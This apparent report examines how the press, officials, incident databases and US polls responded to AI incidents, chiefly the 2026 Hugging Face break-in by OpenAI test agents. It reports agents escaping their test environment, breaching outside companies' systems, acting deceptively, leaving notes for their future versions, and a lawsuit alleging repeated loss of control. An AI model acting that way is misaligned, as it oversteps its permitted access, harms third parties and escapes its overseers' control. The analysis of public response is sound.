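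### What officials asked for

Two members of Congress were the first to act, introducing a bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The timing doesn't show that the break-in prompted the bill, since its sponsors may well have drafted it beforehand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later briefed lawmakers on the incident.

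State officials focused on the company. On 3 August, Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman to demand an explanation. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this type until it could run them safely. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) frames the incident as both the company's failure and the AI's own action. Bird said that OpenAI had "badly managed a security test" and, in the next sentence, that "the AI weaponized itself".

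Alabama followed with a subpoena under its consumer protection law on 20 August. Attorney General Steve Marshall announced it on 24 August and called the incident an "AI lab leak" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* goes through the subpoena's 16 requests, one of which is for OpenAI to identify everyone who ever raised a safety concern about testing any model. None of the requests mentions harm to people in Alabama, and OpenAI could contest them on that ground.

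The subpoena also shows how news reports can become part of an official inquiry. One request repeats wording from a Reuters story about agents that left notes for future versions of themselves, and cites the story in a footnote. Two others cite OpenAI's blog post. The attorneys general had repeated the early account of the agents' motive, writing that the intrusion "was intended to steal an answer key", three weeks before METR and Redwood published a different explanation.

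California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in by early September, according to a POLITICO report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta already had some responsibility for OpenAI, having helped clear its restructuring in 2025 in return for binding commitments on security.

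Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's admission. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of unfair business practices, deceiving the public and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then withheld the details. California wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

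Like Newton's argument, the complaint combines two claims. It alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and may act destructively or deceptively to finish a task, and that OpenAI knew this when it removed their protections. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, had published two reports and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

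The story that trolls had corrupted Tay left officials with nobody to pursue. In 2026, even officials who spoke of AI weaponising itself named a company as responsible. The "rogue" frame may have softened coverage of OpenAI in the first few days, but it didn't stop state officials from pursuing the company. By November, some headline writers had also become warier of the word. The headline of Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, puts it in quotation marks.

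### How many people had heard

Newport wrote that he had received more emails about the break-in than about any other recent AI story. But his readers follow technology, and the only evidence about less specialised audiences suggests that many people never heard about the break-in.

Most participants in focus groups run by Engagious, a message-testing firm, had not heard of the incident before their session, and many were horrified when they learned of it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, 23 and 30 days after OpenAI's admission.

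The scripts argued for regulating AI. In the first round, they based the case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. The firm reported that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

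The result makes sense because conservatives who distrusted warnings from the people selling AI could still be alarmed by something AI had done. It also fits Slovic's idea of signal value, since the break-in hurt nobody physically. After hearing about the break-in, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

But the firm had also changed other parts of the script. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which probably prompted some of those film titles. It also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious thinks the account of the break-in made the difference. That may be right, but a proper test would have changed only that part and assigned people to the two versions at random.

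The groups were small by design, and Engagious does not say how large they were or who sponsored the research. The aim was to find a message that works, so the script presented the break-in in its most worrying form, including the agents' deception. The script also had a smaller effect on policy views than on fear. Participants in the first round had already supported all six proposed measures, including government safety tests and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

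The finding that "most" people in the groups had missed the story therefore can't be converted into a national percentage. It is also unclear how Engagious asked about awareness. Someone might remember that OpenAI's software had hacked another company but not recognise the name Hugging Face. Still, if the story had reached nearly everyone, it would be surprising for a majority to have missed it in groups from both political sides.

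No national poll of awareness is known. YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility when an AI system gets into other organisations' computers during testing:

| Most responsible | Share of British public |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI breached | 7% |
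| Don't know | 14% |

Respondents could answer this without having heard of any real case, so the poll measures blame rather than awareness. It also cannot show whether people accepted the idea of rogue AI, because the answers YouGov reports do not include blaming the AI itself. Even so, 56% is a high share to blame the company after weeks of headlines about models acting on their own. Most respondents also wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes (64%) and stricter government regulation of testing (61%). Only 24% favoured leaving the industry to regulate itself.

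| | Attack on the Matplotlib maintainer | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported first | Scott Shambaugh, on his own website, in early 2026 | Hugging Face, on 16 July 2026; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
| Days until general news carried it | Unknown | Four after the notice; none after OpenAI's admission |
| What carried it there | Shambaugh's account and technology sites; reach in general news unclear | OpenAI's admission, AP stories and comparisons with science fiction |
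| Share of the public known to have heard of it | No known poll | No known national poll; most participants in small US focus groups had not |
| What officials did | No known action | A letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena in August 2026; California's suit in November |

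## What incident databases show, and what they miss

Three of the largest public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Hugging Face break-in, while the OECD's monitor had at least ten by early September 2026. This difference makes it harder to use the collections to compare the break-in with hundreds of less famous failures.

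Incident databases are good for finding cases and reasonably good for seeing which kinds of failure the press covers. They are poor measures of how often AI fails and only rough measures of how much attention a failure received.

### How a report becomes an entry

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation authorities' records of accidents and near misses, and on the numbered list that security specialists use for known software flaws. The database was meant to let engineers and product managers check what had gone wrong with similar systems before releasing their own. It accepts reports of "harms or near harms". Anyone can submit a link to a news article or other public document. Editors attach it to an existing incident or open a new one, so all reports on an event share one number. By late 2026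 the incident numbers had reached at least 1783.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, a specialist in reputation management. People choose its entries, as they do for the AI Incident Database, but its scope is wider because it can include controversies that involve no harm and automation that doesn't use AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's classification of harms is based on more than 2,000 incidents and includes people whom technical lists often miss, such as those who never used the system that affected them.

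The OECD relies on software for its monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles. The software compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, then either merges the event with one of them or creates a new entry.

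The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Under these definitions, Facebook's negotiating bots would be a hazard at most, though they could easily appear on a list of controversies.

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries, but not all of them recorded something that had gone wrong. At least 11 of the 18 newest were hazards, and three of those were just warnings, from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, Bill Gates, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The monitor's software also applies its definitions of "incident" and "hazard" loosely. For example, it classified a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident rather than a hazard, even though bank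 staff and police stopped the scam before the 81-year-old man it targeted lost any money.

### Report counts for familiar cases

McGregor suggested that the number of reports attached to an incident could indicate how much interest it aroused. Several of the cases described earlier can test this:

| Case | Reports in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's death | 38 |
| Tay | 28 |
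| Lee Luda | 13 |
| Hugging Face break-in | 12 |
| The Belgian man's death | 7 |
| Bing's Sydney | 7 |
| Average incident, January 2017 to June 2023 | About 5 |

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 2,724 articles about 529 incidents from the database, an average of about five per incident. The typical incident probably has fewer than five, because a few famous cases pull the average up. Some incidents have only one report. One of these, in the AI Incident Database, concerns an 11-year-old whom Character.AI's chatbots reportedly exposed to sexual and violent content. The Setzer case, which centres on the same company's product, has 38 reports.

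Attention is clearly very uneven, but ranking the cases by number of reports makes little sense as a measure of public interest. Sydney was on the front page of The New York Times, and a single Google News collection had 27 headlines about it, so the database's seven reports were never a fair sample of that coverage. Lee Luda hardly reached casual readers outside South Korea but has almost twice as many reports. The figure for Sydney comes from a test copy of the database's *Microsoft* page, so the live entry may have grown since.

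The list of reports for the Hugging Face break-in is also incomplete. Of the 12 reports in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, eight come from news outlets, three are statements by the two companies, and one is a reconstruction by outside researchers. None comes from the Associated Press, whose stories ran in local papers in several places. The analysis by METR and Redwood Research, which corrected the reported number of agents and their reported motive, is missing too. The database has 16 reports for an incident in which an Anthropic research model got into a real company's application during a test, but the higher count doesn't show that more people heard about it.

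This is partly because editors add reports when they have time. An early listing, AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym*, shows three reports for the break-in, and by late November there were 12. AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604*, a Japanese version of the entry, gives its creation date as 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission and six days after Hugging Face's notice. So the editors, like most newspapers, took up the story once OpenAI was named.

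The number of reports listed for an incident can also fall. AI Incident Database's *Incident 106* lists 13 reports on Lee Luda, but its *Luda* lists 11 under a more cautious title, presumably because someone revised the entry. The 13 reports are all in English and from 2021, so they leave out the Korean-language coverage, which must have been by far the largest part, and the damages a court awarded in 2025.

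The Setzer entry mostly covers the filing of a lawsuit. Of the 38 reports in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 826*, 34 date from the weeks around the filing in October 2024. They include the complaint and an article from Digital Camera World. Two of the remaining four cover the settlement, and no headline mentions the important court ruling of May 2025 or Megan Garcia's testimony to the Senate. A separate entry, about chatbots that pose as therapists, also lists Setzer among the people harmed and has two reports of its own. Editors decide whether one death belongs in one entry or two, and either choice is defensible.

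Editors also influence which incidents get an entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviews the 148 incidents the database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Daniel Atherton, the editor, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and searched back through the local press for more. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

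The same caution applies to the total. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* lists 109 incidents added in the previous three months, so the number of new entries rose by more than a third. But many of the new entries describe older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021 and a failed earthquake warning in 2023. An active editor can make AI incidents appear to surge in a quarter when nothing unusual happened. The editor's work is still valuable, because without it almost nobody outside Kosovo would have a record of those cases.

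### One break-in, ten entries

The OECD's software doesn't depend on one editor's interests, but it has trouble detecting stories it has already recorded. Five of the OECD's entries from late July describe the same attack. The earliest, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dates from 21 July. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* followed on 25 July, and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) on 26 July. The monitor added two more on 28 July, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026).

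| Entry | Attackers | Date of the attack | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Several models | Not given | Hugging Face |
| 25 July | One agent | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face |
| 26 July | One "rogue" system | 22 July | Hugging Face |
| 28 July | One agent | Not given | Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs |
| 28 July | Two models | Not given | Hugging Face and four other platforms |

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Comparing the summaries should then catch the duplicates, but the summaries differ on who attacked whom and when, so a program could reasonably take them for different incidents. The software also writes each summary when it creates the entry, so the wrong date in the third row may stay there.

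Another five entries followed up the story or mixed it with something else. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers the company's internal inquiry, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) covers the agents' message board. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is about a pause in development, which is a response to an incident rather than an incident. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) retells the break-in as a story about a new feature of OpenAI's coding tool. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the break-in with a different event, in which agents posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site.

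Most incidents don't stay in the news for seven weeks, so the monitor's total is probably not ten times too high. But the monitor overcounts famous incidents more, because an incident that makes the news once gets one entry and an incident with a long series of revelations gets many. A count of its entries therefore partly measures how long stories last. The four-day limit isn't the only cause of duplicates. On 4 December 2026 the monitor listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice. It classed both entries as hazards because investors feared that AI might one day break the currency's encryption.

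### What the collections reveal about coverage

The databases are more reliable on what the press covers. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a paper by three students at George Washington University, used software to group the AI Incident Database's reports by how similar their text was. From 2015 to 2018, robots and self-driving cars formed some of the clearest groups. By 2019 reports had shifted towards systems that affect many people at once, such as predictive policing, and from 2023 ChatGPT and other generative AI attracted much of the attention. The number of reports fell in 2022, but the students attribute this to the database taking in less material that year rather than to fewer incidents.

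In January 2026 an analysis by TIME found that reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Some of this rise is surely real, but the comparison exaggerates it because poor data collection made the 2022 count too low. TIME also found that in 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell, while reports of harmful relationships between people and chatbots rose. This comparison between subjects is more reliable, as long as the database's editors did not change their focus.

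OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using shares. The paper sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds three patterns of attention: increasing, intermittent and declining. A theme with a declining share can still be getting more coverage. If reports on privacy rose by half while all reports doubled, for example, the share for privacy would fall by a quarter. According to the monitor's front page, incidents as a whole also seem to be getting more media attention, but they make up a smaller share of all AI news.

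The intermittent pattern resembles the last stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public interest is low but occasionally revives. A new event or court date may give editors a reason to return to a subject, as Garcia's lawsuit did several times.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied the news directly instead of using an incident database. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, they gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had a language model summarise every negative effect of AI that the articles mentioned. This produced 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles. Broad risks to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content, effects on thinking, existential risks and environmental risks.

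Existential risk ranked fifth, so on this evidence talk of extinction did not crowd out harms that have already happened, at least in the total number of mentions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt and critics with quite different politics have complained that it does. But a passing remark counts as much as a front-page story in this total, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls.

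Their other paper compares six countries and finds that the press in each emphasizes different AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall, but they were much less common in India and Israel than in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Africa. Within the US, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. An American's idea of what usually goes wrong with AI may therefore depend on which newspaper they read. A database that draws mainly on one country or one kind of outlet will also reflect the priorities of its sources.

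Both samples end in October 2024, the month Garcia sued Character.AI. The six-country study found that, until then, the press paid little attention to risks from the way people interact with AI, the category in which the AI Incident Database places Setzer's death. TIME's figures show that reports in that category rose the following year. The lawsuits may well have caused the increase, although ChatGPT's growth would have produced more such cases anyway.

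To study what happens after an incident, Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from all three databases, with one article per entry, and used a language model to extract the responses reported in the articles. MIT's existing list of ways to reduce AI risk didn't cover many of these responses, so the researchers added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. They could classify 6,893 entries, and in each database more than three quarters of those included at least one of the added types. After an AI failure, the press often seems to report a lawsuit, a ban or a denial, and not only a better safeguard.

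But a single article can only cover what has happened by the time it is published. An article about Lee Luda from January 2021 would report that the company had suspended the bot, but not the fine that followed in April. The study also doesn't check whether anyone carried out the responses or whether they worked. The OECD's monitor supplied almost two thirds of the responses counted, so any story it entered ten times could be counted ten times instead of once.

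### Failures that never made the news

The most serious weakness of these databases is that they are built from news, so they cannot count failures that news outlets did not report. Better editing and the removal of duplicates would not fix this. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes media reports as a starting point because many incidents never become public.

The AI Incident Database dates the incident involving Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, to 14 February 2023, the day general news outlets took up the story. But Deepa Gupta's complaint about the chatbot had been on Microsoft's own website since 23 November 2022. A researcher who used the database's date to measure the delay between failure and general news coverage would find no delay, when it was actually almost three months. The delay is known only because Sydney later became famous enough for someone to look for earlier reports.

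This makes the databases a poor test of theories about why incidents spread. To check Slovic's idea that eerie but harmless failures attract more attention than harmful, mundane ones, a researcher would need the mundane failures that got no coverage, and those have no entry. Comparing only incidents that made the news would probably make the difference look smaller than it is. Researchers also can't use the databases to estimate what share of AI failures reach the press, because the total number of failures is unknown.

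Comparing databases tends to underestimate the total number of incidents. The method resembles how biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark the fish in one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second. If one database had 1,000 incidents, another had 800, and 400 were in both, the total would be about 1,000 × 800 ÷ 400, or 2,000, provided the two lists were independent. But databases that draw on the same newspapers aren't independent. Both include the famous incidents and miss the obscure ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

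The bias can also reinforce itself. Allaham and colleagues took some of the search terms for their six-country study from articles in the AI Incident Database. This was a sensible way to widen the search, but terms from known failures work best for finding more failures of the same kind.

### Reports from users and companies

One remedy is to let people report failures directly. The OECD is developing an open submission process based on a common reporting framework, which it says has 29 criteria. A form that long may suit a regulator or a company better than someone like Gupta, who only wanted to complain about a rude chatbot. Direct reports would also need checking, and a database editor would have had as much trouble confirming Gupta's quotations as Fortune did.

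The AI Incident Database accepts failures that nobody has reported elsewhere only if they have the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. It calls these variants. The rule is a reasonable protection against hoaxes, but it excludes unpublished failures of new kinds, which are the ones engineers most need to hear about.

The OECD also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These would be especially useful in cases like Lee Luda's, where an official investigation revealed the most serious failure after much of the foreign press had lost interest.

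Disclosure by companies could fill a larger gap, because failures in internal tests may have no outside witnesses. Without Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's admission, the public might never have learned of the break-in. But when disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes its failures will have more entries than a competitor that hides them, and careless readers will conclude that its systems are more dangerous. Laws that require every large developer to report failures would reduce this disadvantage.

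Even complete reporting would give only a count of failures, not a rate. McGregor notes that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and partly credits the industry's habit of recording and studying its accidents. That rate can be calculated because airlines know how far they fly. To calculate one for AI, someone would have to publish how much people use each system as well as how often it fails, and none of the three databases collects usage figures.

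## What polls show about awareness and concern

Polls in the United States found one sharp rise in concern about AI, between December 2022 and August 2023. Answers to the question that showed this rise have barely changed since, though several other measures got worse in 2025 and 2026. Nobody can trace either change to a particular incident, mainly because pollsters almost never ask people which incidents they have heard of. Incident databases record failures but don't show whether those failures changed public opinion.

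### The jump between 2022 and 2023

Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) charts the answers, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the dates of each survey:

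| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern has risen 15 points since 2021, and 14 of those points came between the second and third surveys. Pew asked the same question in both, so a change in wording can't explain the jump. (The 2021 version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the answers hardly differed from those of 2022.) The "equally" group shrank by ten points and the "more excited" group by five, so many of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before, though national totals can't show whose views changed.

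The December survey began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most people got to know chatbots between these two surveys. Two AI incidents made the news in the same months. Sydney reached the front page, and La Libre reported the Belgian man's death. There was also AI news that did not involve incidents. OpenAI released its much stronger GPT-4 model, the open letter called for a pause, Hollywood's writers went on strike with limits on AI among their demands, and AI executives signed the statement on the risk of extinction.

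Two surveys more than seven months apart can't separate the effects of these events. The rise might have come in a single week in February or gradually through the spring, and the responses don't include people's reasons. The simplest explanation is that AI had suddenly become visible. Coverage on major English-language news sites grew more than sixfold after ChatGPT's release, and a larger share of it mentioned danger. Sydney may have contributed, but about half of US adults had heard nothing about chatbots when it was in the news.

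Concern stopped climbing after August 2023. The share expressing concern stayed between 50% and 52%, even though the Setzer and Raine lawsuits and all of Grok's scandals came after that date. This is good evidence that none of them had a large, lasting effect on this measure, and it suggests that incidents don't regularly move national opinion.

The polls could easily have missed smaller effects. If half of all adults heard of an incident and one in twenty of those moved into the "more concerned" group, the national figure would rise by 2.5 points, about the smallest change that two polls the size of Pew's latest (3,488 people) can reliably detect. The question also does not measure changes in intensity, since someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times.

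### Different questions, different trends

Other pollsters did find change over time. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares telephone polls from April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on yearly surveys conducted with Bentley University. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys four months apart. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its roughly 1,300 respondents both times, so the differences it found are less likely to come from chance differences between samples.

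| Share of US adults who | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Think AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
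| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Expect AI to reduce jobs | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Expect AI to reduce jobs | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Expect AI to reduce jobs | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |

While Pew's results stayed flat, the share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the rise may come from people who previously had no opinion. Quinnipiac also offers no middle option, whereas Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. A person with mixed feelings could therefore count as worried in Quinnipiac's poll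 and neutral in Gallup's.

The starting date matters just as much. Gallup's figure for harm was 40% in 2023, then fell to 31% and rose again. A chart that begins in 2025 would show a sharp rise in concern, while one that begins in 2023 would show concern rising again after a temporary dip. Annenberg's small decline in pessimism is well within the range of chance, but the rise in opposition to data centres is larger than chance would likely explain.

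The subject of the question can even reverse the result. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which voters thought AI hurt privacy by a margin of 50 points but people's daily lives by only five. Quinnipiac's margin on daily life had been 21 points a month earlier.

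Questions about extinction vary even more. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, in a poll that ended on 3 June. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in September a Politico poll found that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording, because a person can see a moderate chance of disaster without thinking it likely. The two polls are therefore weak evidence that fear more than doubled over the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

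### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

Pew finished its 2026 survey on 28 June, about two weeks before the break-in. Annenberg's interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. Neither survey can show whether the incident affected opinion, although readers might assume otherwise if the figures are labelled "June–July 2026".

The best available comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question about AI's effect on daily life before and after the break-in. In March, 55% expected more harm than good. In September, the share was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the March release. Two months of news about the break-in, followed by new warnings from the industry, had apparently not changed opinion on this question.

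AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought so, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly and a quarter thought the pace was about right. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey from February in which about two thirds already said that AI was advancing too quickly, so the September result does not seem to be a reaction to the summer's events. Nearly a fifth of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, an answer that is almost absent from AP-NORC's results and that would normally lower the other shares. If anything, then, AP-NORC's figure should have been higher than Pew's even without the break-in.

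Other September polls suggest that worry was growing. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters and the pollster Ipsos began asking in March. The rise could be due to chance, since the poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reported growing concern, based on a poll of 18–21 September. The poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. One would expect the break-in to increase that worry, but a majority in September doesn't show that the worry was new.

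Even if opinion did shift in September, other events could explain it. Landymore reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned that month and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading US companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Reuters found that 69% of adults had followed news about such calls. The August figure of 36% came after OpenAI's admission, so the rise to 39% fits the timing of the resignation and the slowdown calls better than the timing of the break-in.

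The break-in may have affected public opinion even though Quinnipiac's result stayed flat. People could learn that AI agents had attacked a software company, become more afraid of losing control of AI, and still expect no more harm in their own daily lives than before. A repeated question about AI acting on its own would have been a better test. In September, after the break-in, 52% of respondents told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. There is no earlier figure to show whether the gap had narrowed.

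### Jobs, power bills, personal use and party

Worry about jobs is the best-supported explanation for the recent rise in pessimism. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Pew all found more people expecting AI to reduce employment. The pattern by age also fits this explanation. Among adults under 30 in Gallup's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points, the largest increase of any age group. Quinnipiac University (2025) had already reported that people with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and people with higher incomes to see it as a benefit.

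In Pew's surveys, the share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by seven points between August 2024 and June 2026, but the share more concerned than excited about AI rose by one. Presumably many of those who newly expected job losses were already concerned. People also worry more about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected fewer jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

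Data centres have made AI a local political issue, but they don't seem to explain general pessimism about it. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same. Opposition rose more among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, than among Democrats. People can also oppose a data centre for reasons that have nothing to do with fear of chatbots. In March, Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Since 65% of adults opposed a local data centre, about 47% of all adults both opposed one and cited electricity costs.

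In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users were pessimistic about its effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. This could mean that use reassures people, or that worried people avoid AI. National trends suggest that any reassuring effect is not strong. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that expectations of harm rose. Young adults use chatbots the most, yet Gottfried and colleagues found them more likely than older people to expect AI to have a negative effect on society.

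Half of the people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who reported knowing a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people who saw AI as riskier knew more about ChatGPT. But in the paper's own survey, academic AI experts rated AI's risks lower than the public did, so greater knowledge doesn't go with greater concern in every group.

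Party loyalty has mattered more to opinions about AI since 2024. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% by February 2026, after Donald Trump returned to office. Among Democrats, it rose by 20 points, to 74%. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the national figure rose only from 62% to 67%. A new partisan gap also appeared in trust in AI companies.

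By September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov found a similar split, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. Trump has opposed slowing development because of competition with China, so some Republicans may be following his lead and some Democrats may be reacting against it. But party cues have limits, since about 8 in 10 adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority.

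Incidents are the hardest explanation to test, because pollsters rarely ask people what made them worried. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) comes close, using a July survey in contested congressional districts to test which statements about AI people found most concerning. Statements about harm to children and rising prices ranked highest. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online. The lawsuits against chatbot companies over teenagers' deaths may have made fears about children's safety more vivid, but parents had already worried about social media for years.

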